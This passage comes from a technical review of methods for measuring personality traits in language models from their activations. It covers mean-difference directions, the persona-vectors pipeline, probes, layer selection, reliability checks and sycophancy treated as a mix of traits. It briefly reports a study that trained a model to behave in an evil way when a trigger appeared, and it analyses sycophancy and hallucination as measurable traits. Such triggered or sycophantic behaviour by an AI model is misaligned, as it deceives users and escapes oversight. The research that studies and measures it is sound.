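Subtracting the midpoint also matters. Without it, the low mean scores −0.707, the high mean 2.121 and the new text 1.414. Zero then falls a quarter of the way from the low mean to the high mean, only because of where the activations happen to lie. Treating every positive score as "conscientious" would misclassify texts that score between 0 and 0.707, the midpoint. Even the midpoint may not be neutral. If the low texts are caricatures of carelessness and the high texts are ordinary good work, most ordinary texts will score high.

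Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a scale that is easier to read. They compute

*c* = (*h* − μ⁻) · *d* / (*d* · *d*)

which is 0 at the low mean and 1 at the high mean. In the example, *c* = 6/8 = 0.75. They then have a language model rate the high and low responses for the trait from 0 to 100, and use *c* to interpolate between the two average ratings. If those averages were 90 and 10, a value of 0.75 would become 70. This assumes that ratings rise in a straight line between the poles. Their algorithm also limits *c* to the range from 0 to 1, so it can't distinguish a model at the high mean from one well beyond it.

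### When length enters the direction

Now suppose the high texts were also longer than the low ones, and the extra length raises the second entry by 2. The high mean becomes (3, 3, 0), the difference (2, 2, −2), the direction (0.577, 0.577, −0.577) and the midpoint (2, 2, 1). The table gives each score as a fraction of the distance from the midpoint to the high mean.

| Text | Activation | Lengths matched | High texts longer |
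|---|---|---|---|
| The new text | (3, 4, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Short text, midway on the trait | (2, 1, 1) | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Long text, midway on the trait | (2, 3, 1) | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The new text now scores as high as the average high text, and two thirds of that score comes from the entry that tracks length. The contaminated direction still has a cosine of 0.82 with the clean one, so comparing the two would raise little suspicion.

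One remedy in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* is to remove the unwanted direction from the difference. For example, if comparing long and short texts that don't differ in the trait gives a length direction of (0, 1, 0), removing that part of (2, 2, −2) recovers the trait direction, (2, 0, −2). The recovery is exact here because length and trait affect different entries. Where they overlap, the subtraction also removes some of the trait, so it is safer to match the texts in the first place. The paper also replaced the mean difference with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, but the resulting direction still mostly captured the answer label.

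### The persona vectors pipeline

Writing hundreds of matched texts for every trait is slow. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the work with a method they called persona vectors, which many later studies have adopted. They developed it for instruct models and tested it on traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts).

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) run this whole pipeline on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for eight traits that matter in a chatbot, such as empathy, formality and toxicity. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. For empathy, the opposed instructions were to show deep understanding or detachment. Haiku also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama responded to all 40 under each of the ten prompts,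 giving 400 responses per trait.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the high prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the low prompts that scored below 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each group, and took the difference between the two averages.

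Other versions differ in size and in how they filter responses. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, crossed 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, and had the judge check that responses were coherent as well as in character. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a score of at least 50 on both. *Persona Vectors in Games* keeps a question only if the high response passes and the low response fails. This paired rule is better because a filter that drops responses from only one group leaves the two groups answering different questions, and the direction can then partly reflect a difference in topic.

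Even after filtering out responses in which the model ignored its instruction, activations on the remaining responses can carry information about the system prompt if it is still in place. The direction may then partly represent the instruction to be empathetic, as well as features of the response itself. Using several phrasings of the instruction makes the direction less dependent on particular words, but every high-trait response still follows a request for the trait. A researcher could check for this by feeding the same responses back in without the system prompt and comparing the resulting direction with the original.

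To predict a chatbot's personality before it had written anything, Karny and colleagues projected the activations at the last token of its system prompt. They tested the scores on 25 new prompts per trait, which Haiku wrote, five at each of five trait levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variance in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. These results show that the score can detect how strongly a prompt is written to elicit a trait. Karny and colleagues call this predictive validity, but they compared the scores with the levels requested from Haiku, not with how the resulting chatbots behaved.

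They also label a positive projection "empathetic" and a negative one "unempathetic" without subtracting a midpoint, which is the error in the example above. Subtracting a midpoint taken from the responses might not fix this, since activations on a prompt's last token can have a different average. Shorter prompts also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. They suggest this is because averaging over more tokens adds noise, but they computed the scores from a single token, so the cause remains unclear.

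*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to behave in an evil way whenever a trigger appeared, and found that responses with larger projections on the evil vector also received higher evil ratings. This is encouraging, but responses from a model trained to switch between two extremes are easier to rank than ordinary replies that differ only slightly.

The pipeline also needs a model that can and will display the trait on request. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not build vectors from the earliest stages of training because the model's output was incoherent or out of character, though they note that a representation could exist before the method can find it. Refusals cause the same problem in finished models, as Zeng and colleagues found with "evil". Karny and colleagues suspect that refusals weakened the hallucination vector. *Personas Seem to Shape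 How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that extracting a trait such as assertiveness under different personas gives different vectors, some of which work better as probes than others. A vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore measure the trait poorly when the model adopts another persona.

### Other ways to find a direction

Mean differences use only two levels of a trait. When the examples have graded scores, regression can use the levels in between. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, with a short explanation for every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description without the name. They then gave the model each description along with ten unrelated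 requests, recorded its activations, and fitted

*s* = *w* · *a* + *b* + ε

where *s* is a trait score, *a* is the average activation of all characters with that score, and *w* becomes the trait direction.

Averaging characters with equal scores made the directions steadier, but it leaves at most 41 data points, because ten items on a five-point scale allow only 41 different totals. An activation in this model has 8,192 entries, so many directions can fit the scores perfectly, and only new examples can show whether the chosen one is any good. Frising and Balcells tested theirs on trait adjectives, with good results. They also tried directions of greatest variance, which need no labels, and found them nearly perpendicular to the regression directions at the last token, so the largest differences between activations evidently had little to do with personality.

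If the labels are only high and low, the usual alternative is a logistic probe, which estimates the probability that a text is high on the trait:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) lists both linear probes and projections onto a mean difference as ways to detect a concept in an activation. Training a probe finds a direction that separates the labelled texts well, whereas a mean difference is the average activation for the high texts minus the average for the low texts.

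The earlier example shows how a probe's weights can differ from the mean difference. The trait changed the first and third entries equally, by 2 and −2. Suppose the first entry also varies more between texts at the same trait level, with a variance of 4, while the third has a variance of 1. For normally distributed activations with uncorrelated entries, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights proportional to (0.5, 0, −2). The third entry gets four times as much weight as the first because it is less noisy. If the noise in two entries is correlated, a probe may even give weight to an entry that the trait doesn't affect, to cancel noise in the other. Adjusting for noise helps the probe detect the trait but makes it a poor description of how the model represents the trait. The mean difference is usually the better choice for steering or for comparing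 the geometry of several traits.

Probes also overfit easily. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts tested, because each activation vector had far more entries than there were examples. With that many entries, a probe can usually separate even randomly labelled examples, so accuracy on the training texts is almost no evidence that the probe has learned the concept.

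For plain detection, the choice between mean differences and probes may not matter much. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. The test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. Mean differences and probes performed about equally well, and sparse autoencoders did clearly worse, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. Many of the concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, were more concrete than a personality trait, so the ranking might differ for traits.

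A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active parts,

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any given text and each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature. Because training needs no trait labels, the features don't inherit the flaws of a set of contrast pairs. The researcher still needs labelled texts to find the relevant feature, and those texts can favour the wrong one. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by taking the feature whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, then testing it on new texts.

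However, a broad trait may not have its own feature. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* notes that detecting a more general concept can take several specific features, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger autoencoders may learn narrower features, not only ones that smaller autoencoders missed. A small autoencoder might have a feature for conscientiousness where a larger one has separate features for punctuality and tidiness. A score based on a single feature could then measure only part of the trait, like the tidy-desk questionnaire. Autoencoders are most useful when a researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for or wants to see what a trait direction consists of.

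Finally, a researcher can select individual neurons, each a single number within a layer's computation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares two ways of choosing them. Selecting by the weights of a logistic probe, trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, worked better for very small sets. Selecting by the largest mean difference generally did as well once the set reached between five and ten neurons. Harada and Hamada ranked the 60 questionnaire items by each neuron's activation and kept the neurons for which one trait's items ranked near the top. Neuron selection is useful for finding where in a layer the information lies or for intervening on a small part of the model, but a trait score based on it leaves out any information in the other neurons.

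### Where trait information appears, and how to choose a layer

Studies seem to disagree about how deep in a model persona and trait information appears, though much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers, while Harada and Hamada could decode the Big Five a fifth of the way through.

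Cintas and colleagues used 14 sets of statements written by a language model, covering the Big Five, five ethical theories and four political positions. Each set had 300 statements that matched a persona and 300 that did not. They ran the statements through three instruct models with 32 layers, took the activations at the last token, reduced them to their principal components and measured how far apart the two groups were. For conscientiousness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between group centres grew from 0.37 in an early layer to 27.47 in the last.

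Most of that growth probably occurs because each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations and the distances between them tend to get larger with depth. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups and doesn't depend on scale, rose much less, from 0.635 to 0.813. The groups were therefore already fairly distinct in the early layer. Part of that early separation may come from surface features, such as how the statements end, because the last token's activation contains little of the sentence's meaning at that point.

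Activation entries that distinguish a trait from its absence evidently don't always distinguish it from other traits. Cintas and colleagues searched the last layer of Llama 3 for the set of entries that best picked out each persona. When the alternative was statements that did not match conscientiousness, the search found conscientious statements with a precision of 0.999, meaning that almost everything it picked was correct. Precision fell to 0.47 when the alternative was statements expressing the other four traits. For agreeableness, it fell from 0.997 to 0.42.

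Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, also place personality mainly in the middle and upper layers. They instructed 11 models to answer questions with high neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness, and measured how much the activations reduced a probe's uncertainty about which instruction the model had received. The published values level off at almost exactly 1.0986, the natural logarithm of 3, which is the maximum for three equally common labels. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average was 38% of that maximum in layers 0 to 3, 80% in layers 4 to 7, 95% in layers 8 to 11, and practically all of it from layer 12 onwards. So most of the information was available in the first third of the network. The prompt also stated the label, which gives the probe an easy way to succeed.

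Harada and Hamada attribute the different results to the task, since recognising which trait a statement concerns may take less processing than answering in character. That could explain the contrast with Ju and colleagues, but less so with Cintas and colleagues, whose models also only read statements. A better explanation is that a probe can work with just one direction along which the labels differ, while measures of distance between groups depend on how large that difference is relative to other variation in the activations. In Harada and Hamada's results, the five groups of items mixed more and more in the later layers by the silhouette score, yet the probe could still tell them apart. Trait information can be readable from the early layers onward while making up a larger or smaller share of the activation depending on the texts.

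No single layer is therefore right for every trait and task, and researchers are tempted to try them all and report the best. This inflates results, as it did when Yeo and colleagues reported the best of about a thousand attention heads. Suppose a researcher has 25 prompts and a model with 26 layers, and no layer contains any information about the trait. The score from a layer chosen in advance would still explain about 4% of the variance on average, by chance. If the layers were independent, the score from the best one would typically explain about 20%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller, but also trying three token positions and several extraction methods would increase it again.

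Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit across all eight traits, then reported the fit on the same prompts. Using one layer for every trait limits the bias this introduces. In the same simplified case, selection alone would produce a best average of about 9% over eight traits, so it can't explain their higher figures, although it may inflate the 34% for hallucination. *Persona Vectors in Games* chose layer 20 of 28 partly because it gave stable and interpretable effects, so later evidence of such effects at that layer is less surprising.

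The remedy is to choose the layer, token and method on one set of texts and report results on another. Wu and colleagues did this for steering strength, choosing the best value on half of their instructions and evaluating it on the rest. If there are too few texts to split once, a researcher can divide them into several parts, hold out each part in turn, and repeat the whole selection on the others. The simplest option is to fix one layer in advance for all traits, such as the middle layer that *The Assistant Axis* used for most of its analyses, and also report the results for the other layers.

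## Checking that the score repeats and is not measuring something else

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for conscientiousness, using a layer she chose in advance. She still doesn't know how much the scores would change if she repeated the whole procedure, or whether the direction tracks conscientiousness rather than something correlated with it in her examples.

### Does the score repeat?

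Projecting the same activation onto the same direction always gives the same number, so any variation in the score must come from earlier steps. If the model wrote the example texts, a second run produces different texts, especially at a high sampling temperature. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Different contrast pairs or a paraphrased instruction would also change the direction somewhat. A researcher can measure each source of variation by changing one thing, recomputing the direction and taking its cosine similarity with the original.

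The cheapest check needs no new data. It splits the examples at random into two halves, computes a direction from each half and compares the two, over many splits. The result depends heavily on how much averaging goes into each half. If directions from single runs have an average cosine of *r* with one another, the averages of two sets of *n* runs will have a cosine of about

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

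Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be. With *r* = 0.5 and 15 runs in each half, *R* is 0.94. Averages of runs can therefore have a high split-half correlation even when the individual runs vary a lot.

Ma and colleagues claim that paraphrasing affects their interpolation method, which places a model's neutral activations between a high and a low pole, less than it affects questionnaires. They measured the Big Five in three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10 sets of prompts for each method. The table gives means and standard deviations over the 10 sets for three of the traits in two of the models. For "Rated answers", GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's replies to open questions.

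| Trait and model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Rated answers | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Openness, Llama 3 8B | 72.5 ± 5.8 | 86.0 ± 3.4 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness, Llama 3 8B | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
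| Extraversion, Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Extraversion, Llama 3 8B | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

Interpolation had the smallest spread for every trait and model. This is partly a real advantage, because the high, low and neutral conditions all use the same questions, so new questions shift all three together and the shift largely cancels. But the comparison also favours interpolation, because a questionnaire score is based on 10 or 24 answers per trait, while the interpolation score averages activations over whole responses to a set of questions. Capping scores at the two poles can also reduce the spread.

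Reliability depends on how small the spread is relative to the differences one wants to detect. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has no spread, but it isn't reliable. On conscientiousness, the two models' interpolation scores are 1.05 points apart, or about 1.7 times their typical spread. Their scores on the 120-item questionnaire are 4.8 points apart, or 0.9 times the spread. So interpolation is less than twice as good as the questionnaire at telling these two models apart on this trait, although its spread is seven to ten times smaller.

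The methods also rank Qwen and Llama in opposite order on openness. Qwen scores 10 points higher than Llama on the 50-item questionnaire and about 11 points lower with interpolation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute values, and they limit their main claim to lower variance across prompts. Their results support that claim but give no reason to prefer the interpolation score as a measure of openness.

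Changing the kind of text is a harder test than changing the wording. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for the same personas from descriptions, dialogues and narration in the open models OLMo-3 and Apertus. Vectors for the same persona from different kinds of text had cosines below 0.5 with each other. These cosines are far higher than random vectors would give, but whether they are high enough depends on how similar the vectors are to those for other traits. In Apertus, the dialogue vectors had an average steering effect of 18.6 on dialogue prompts and 5.3 on narration prompts, though effects varied widely from prompt to prompt.

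### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed making that comparison by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Two measures of one trait should correlate even when the methods differ, which is convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, which is discriminant validity.

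In this invented example, a researcher extracts directions for conscientiousness (C) and agreeableness (A), once from system prompts and once from short stories. She then scores the same 200 new texts with all four directions and correlates the scores. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, calculated by repeating each extraction.

| | C, prompts | A, prompts | C, stories | A, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
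| C, prompts | (0.97) | | | |
| A, prompts | 0.81 | (0.96) | | |
| C, stories | 0.42 | 0.40 | (0.95) | |
| A, stories | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.78 | (0.94) |

The conscientiousness direction from prompts has excellent reliability, at 0.97. But it correlates 0.81 with the agreeableness direction from the same prompts and only 0.42 with the conscientiousness direction from stories, which is little more than its 0.38 correlation with the agreeableness direction from stories. The score depends far more on where the examples came from than on which trait they were supposed to show. Perhaps the prompts for both traits describe a pleasant, helpful assistant at the high end and an unpleasant one at the low end. Repeating the extraction would not reveal this, because each repetition would reproduce the same contrast.

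The direction would pass only if the two correlations between directions for the same trait (0.42 and 0.45) were clearly higher than every correlation between different traits. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the pattern of correlations among traits to be similar across methods, but checking this takes at least three traits. If there are no suitable texts to score, cosines between directions can replace correlations between scores, although the two can differ, as the Big Five results below show.

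### Six occupational roles

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports most of these checks on directions for occupations. It studies six roles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including a cashier, an athlete, a general professor, a corporations law professor and a lawyer who handles mergers and acquisitions. The last two were chosen to be hard to separate. They know the same field but approach it differently, so a direction that captured only company law could not separate them.

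The model answered the same 90 questions in each role, 15 from that role's domain and 75 from the domains of the other roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues took the activation on each answer and subtracted the activation when the model answered the same question with no role. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the role, from 0 to 3. They kept answers rated 2 or 3, gave the 3s more weight, and averaged the in-domain and out-of-domain results with equal weight. They repeated the whole extraction 30 times per role at each temperature.

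The directions were very stable across repeated extractions. At a temperature of 1, a role's extractions had average cosines with one another of 0.92 to 0.98 on Qwen and 0.91 to 0.95 on Llama. The averages of two random halves had a cosine of at least 0.993, but this adds little because the Spearman–Brown formula predicts almost exactly that value from the lowest of those average cosines. Each role's average direction at higher temperatures had a cosine of at least 0.95 with its direction at temperature 0. These results show that random variation in the answers matters little. Because every extraction used the same questions and role prompts, they don't show whether a paraphrased role prompt would give the same direction.

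The roles were also separable. The average directions for the M&A lawyer and the law professor were 49 to 53 degrees apart on Qwen, depending on the layer (cosines of 0.60 to 0.66), and 37 degrees apart on Llama (cosine of 0.80). The directions overlap a lot, but the extractions varied so little that every one was closest to the average for its own role.

The comparison between question domains comes close to a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with roles as the traits and domains as the methods. At a temperature of 1, in-domain and out-of-domain directions for the same role had an average cosine of 0.79 on Qwen, compared with 0.37 for different roles. On Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. The one clear failure was the cashier on Llama, whose out-of-domain directions matched its in-domain average in only 10% of extractions at one temperature. Llama's law roles also look borderline by the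 stricter standard, because their overlap of 0.80 is about as high as the typical agreement between a single role's two domains. These figures aren't fully comparable, though, because the 0.80 comes from averages over 30 extractions.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then added the vectors to the activations while the models answered questions without a role prompt. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and received the top rating for the role. On Qwen at a temperature of 1, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 32.0%. A random vector of the same size made no detectable difference. GPT-4.1-mini correctly identified which of the six roles an answer came from 36.9% of the time with steering and 17.0% without, which is chance level. Llama's success rate rose by 7.0 points at temperature 0, with no detectable gain at higher temperatures.

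Even on Qwen, steering did no better than telling the model its role in the prompt. The overall difference at a temperature of 1 was too small to detect, but on questions from the role's domain, prompting succeeded 80.0% of the time and steering 55.6%. On Llama, prompting did better by about 20 points. Combining steering with the prompt did better than the prompt alone by 5.0 to 7.8 points wherever the answers stayed coherent.

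Steering also did not make a role last longer. Over 18 conversations of 30 turns each, Qwen drifted out of its role at about the same rate with the vector as with the prompt. When the two were combined, its score started higher, declined faster and ended at the level of the prompt alone. Steering alone led by 13 points in the last five turns, but the researchers chose that window after seeing the first results and call the lead suggestive.

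A vector can be stable and separable and still barely affect behaviour. Llama's vectors passed nearly all the same tests as Qwen's but steered the model only weakly. The reason is unclear and may have little to do with roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used the same method to build a vector for answering in French, and it produced clean, coherent French in 76.7% of Qwen's answers and none of Llama's. Other researchers have steered the same Llama model with vectors that contrast two opposite poles, so the problem may be this particular set-up. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

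Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found a similar gap within one model between how well probes fit their labels and how their directions change behaviour. Probes for "tool-use eagerness" and "risk calibration" explained 79% and 80% of the variance in their labels, and their directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.02). Adding the tool-use direction made the model use tools more, while adding the risk direction only suppressed its existing behaviour.

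Yap also reports that directions for five traits all mainly changed whether the model acted or asked the user for help. The choice of behavioural measures made that result more likely. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user and as deferential if it asked at least once, so the two scores are exact opposites. Discriminant validity can therefore fail because of the outcome measure as well as the direction.

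### Common confounds

Careful contrast pairs reduce confounds, but a researcher still has to check the finished direction for them.

A direction may respond to words such as "organised" or "reliable" rather than the behaviour they describe. Frising and Balcells used trait adjectives to show that their directions work beyond the questionnaire items they were derived from, but a direction that responded only to personality vocabulary would also pass this test. Texts that show the trait without naming it would be a better test.

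The role study had a version of this problem, because Llama named its role in about a quarter of its role-prompted answers ("As a corporate M&A lawyer"). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues rebuilt the vectors without those answers. Every extraction still matched its own role, but the average directions for the M&A lawyer and the athlete changed. Removing the giveaway words and recomputing the vectors is a check that takes little work and can be used for any trait.

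Directions for different traits may share a general positivity component, which separates good from bad, because the high ends of most traits are desirable. Random vectors are a poor baseline here, as in the GPT-J study of trust, and *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) shows how poor they are. In that paper, Zai, Wang and colleagues extracted directions for eight modes of thinking from Carl Jung's theory of personality, and separate directions for pairs of modes. They tried to rebuild each pair's direction as a weighted sum of two single-mode directions and measured the length of the remainder, where 1 means that the sum explained nothing.

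On Llama 3.1 8B, the leftover length averaged 0.38 with the two matching directions, 0.77 with unrelated directions and 1.00 with random vectors. In squared length, the unrelated directions accounted for about 41% of the target. On Gemma 3 4B, the unrelated directions left only 0.38, the same as the matching directions did on Llama. Jung's scheme has little psychometric support, as Zai and colleagues stress, but the lesson about baselines doesn't depend on the scheme being valid.

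The shared component may reflect the shift involved in taking on any role, rather than positivity. In the role study, between 36 and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along the average of all six vectors. Six perpendicular vectors of equal length would give only 17%, which arises because each vector contributes to the average, so the role vectors do overlap. On Qwen, injecting the shared part alone gave an improvement of 4.4 points, while injecting the role-specific remainder gave 16.9.

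A trait score may be measuring style instead, usually length, formality or genre. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found only a weak correlation, between 0.10 and 0.20, between the shared component and answer length. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* sets aside 50 prompts for evaluation, some like the originals, some on new topics and some in new genres. If a "politeness" direction built from workplace messages works on new topics but fails on new genres, it probably reflects features of the genre.

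*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a check on the model's output. The check steers the answers to many instructions, embeds them with a separate model, and measures whether steering always shifts the embeddings the same way. It also compares the shifts from different steering vectors to see whether their effects are distinguishable. Consistent shifts are a good sign, but a vector that made every answer more formal would also produce them.

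**Answer format.** A direction can pick up bullet points, a required opening or an instruction that appears at only one pole, as well as "Yes" and "No" labels like those that misled the classifiers of Blas and colleagues. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ended both the role prompts and the no-role prompt with the same request for a few bullets or short paragraphs, so that its effect would cancel out. They missed a smaller difference, which is that the role prompts replaced a line about the model's identity in Qwen's default prompt. The vectors may therefore partly represent the absence of that line.

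Probes need one more check, because a flexible classifier can learn the quirks of its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Working on grammar, they gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

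To check a trait probe, a researcher could give each character in the texts a random label, train the probe to predict those labels, and test it on new sentences about the same characters. If the probe gets 92% on the trait and 88% on the random labels, most of its success could come from recognising characters. A simpler probe that gets 85% on the trait and 55% on the random labels would be better evidence of trait information. When the gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is small, accuracy can't establish that the trait information is there, though it may be. Testing on characters absent from training checks more directly whether the probe relies on recognising them.

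### How much the Big Five directions overlap

Studies of the Big Five give very different impressions of how much the trait directions overlap. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found "substantial cosine overlap" in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, using directions derived from texts labelled high or low on each trait. One of the five methods they tried for reducing the overlap removed only overlaps above 0.5. Extraversion, the direction this method affected most, kept 0.63 of its original signal, so at least one pair must have overlapped by more than 0.5. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that interference between trait vectors was the main obstacle to steering several traits at once.

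Frising and Balcells describe their regression directions as approximately orthogonal. *PERSONA* describes its directions the same way, although it reports a positive similarity between the "nervous" and "careless" directions.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the extraction method. Suppose that conscientiousness and agreeableness both raise a shared entry of the activation by 2, and each raises one entry of its own by 1. The mean differences are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.80. Now suppose the shared entry has a variance of 16, for reasons unrelated to either trait, while the others have a variance of 1. Dividing each entry by its variance, as the best linear classifier does, gives (0.125, 1, 0) and (0.125, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.02. The same activations can therefore make two traits look closely related or almost independent, depending on the method. Frising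 and Balcells used regression, as did Yap, whose directions were also nearly perpendicular.

Averaging signed cosines can also hide overlap between trait directions. Four of the ten pairs of Big Five traits involve neuroticism, whose high end is the undesirable one. If every cosine had a magnitude of 0.45, negative for those four pairs and positive for the other six, the average would be only 0.09. It is better to report the full table of cosines, or at least the average of their absolute values. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that overlap can also depend on the layer, since directions for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

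Overlap is not always an error, because human traits also correlate. For example, agreeable people tend to be somewhat more conscientious. Psychologists have proposed a "general factor of personality" to explain such patterns, and Blas and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis on it. Psychologists disagree about whether this factor is real or mostly reflects people's wish to look good, which is another form of the worry about positivity.

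Some constructs overlap because their definitions do, as when two inventories both count kindness. Other overlaps may come from the model's training text. *PERSONA* attributes the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" to passages in which anxiety accompanies poor attention. The researcher's examples may also create an overlap, if both poles describe someone unpleasant to work with, and only this kind is plainly a measurement error.

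Crossing the traits in the examples can help to show whether an overlap between conscientiousness and kindness comes from the examples or from the model. The researcher writes equal numbers of texts about people who are careful and kind, careful and harsh, careless and kind, and careless and harsh. Kindness is then balanced between the careful and careless texts, and the average difference between them gives the direction for conscientiousness. If the overlap disappears, it probably came from the original examples. If it remains, the model probably represents the two traits as related, and removing the overlap would remove part of what the model associates with conscientiousness.

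Making the directions perpendicular is a tempting shortcut, but it doesn't make the scores independent. For two directions *v*₁ and *v*₂, the correlation between their scores over a set of texts is

corr(*s*₁, *s*₂) = *v*₁ᵀΣ*v*₂ / √(*v*₁ᵀΣ*v*₁ × *v*₂ᵀΣ*v*₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their entries vary together. If *v*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₂ = (0, 1), the cosine is 0. But if the two entries have a correlation of 0.6 across the texts, so do the scores. Bhandari and colleagues found that effects on other traits also persisted in behaviour after they had removed all the overlap, and the steered text became less fluent.

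One of their methods, which removed overlaps one trait at a time, may have reversed some of the directions. The signal retained went as low as −1.00, and steering towards conscientiousness and extraversion lowered both traits. They conclude that the order of removal destroyed the meaning of the directions, but a value of −1.00 suggests a direction that is intact and points the wrong way. This can happen because the standard algorithm for this calculation leaves the sign arbitrary. Anyone who transforms a direction should check afterwards that the high examples still score higher than the low ones.

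### Sycophancy as a mix of traits

If traits have directions, other dispositions may be combinations of them. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposes this for sycophancy, using the six HEXACO traits. One hypothesis is that a person who is socially confident and patient but immodest flatters others to gain standing. Another is that a person who is flexible and sentimental but lacks curiosity would agree with others to keep harmony.

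So far, Jain and colleagues have computed mean-difference directions for sycophancy and the six HEXACO traits, using 200 contrast pairs for each, in four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, which is odd because HEXACO describes people low in that trait as flattering others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty may increase sycophancy, but their own hypothesis about flattery for standing predicts the reverse. General positivity or a shared conversational style could also produce the similarity, and they say more varied examples are needed to reduce entanglement between the directions.

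Six separate cosines can't show that sycophancy is a mixture of the six traits. When trait directions overlap, sycophancy can resemble extraversion just because both resemble a third trait. Zai and colleagues' method fits this question better because it would estimate the weights of all six traits together and compare what they left unexplained with what six unrelated directions left unexplained.

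Even a good fit would describe how the directions are arranged, not what causes the model's behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy by steering with directions for roles such as a sceptic, and compared these with a sycophancy direction. Every role direction had a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17 with the sycophancy direction, so they were nearly perpendicular to it. Yet steering with some of them reduced sycophancy about as much as steering with the sycophancy direction. The small component they share with it may have caused the reduction, since a small component can have a large effect on later layers, or the roles may have changed the model's answers in another way. The cosines can't show which explanation is right.

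## Comparing the model's trait structure with people's

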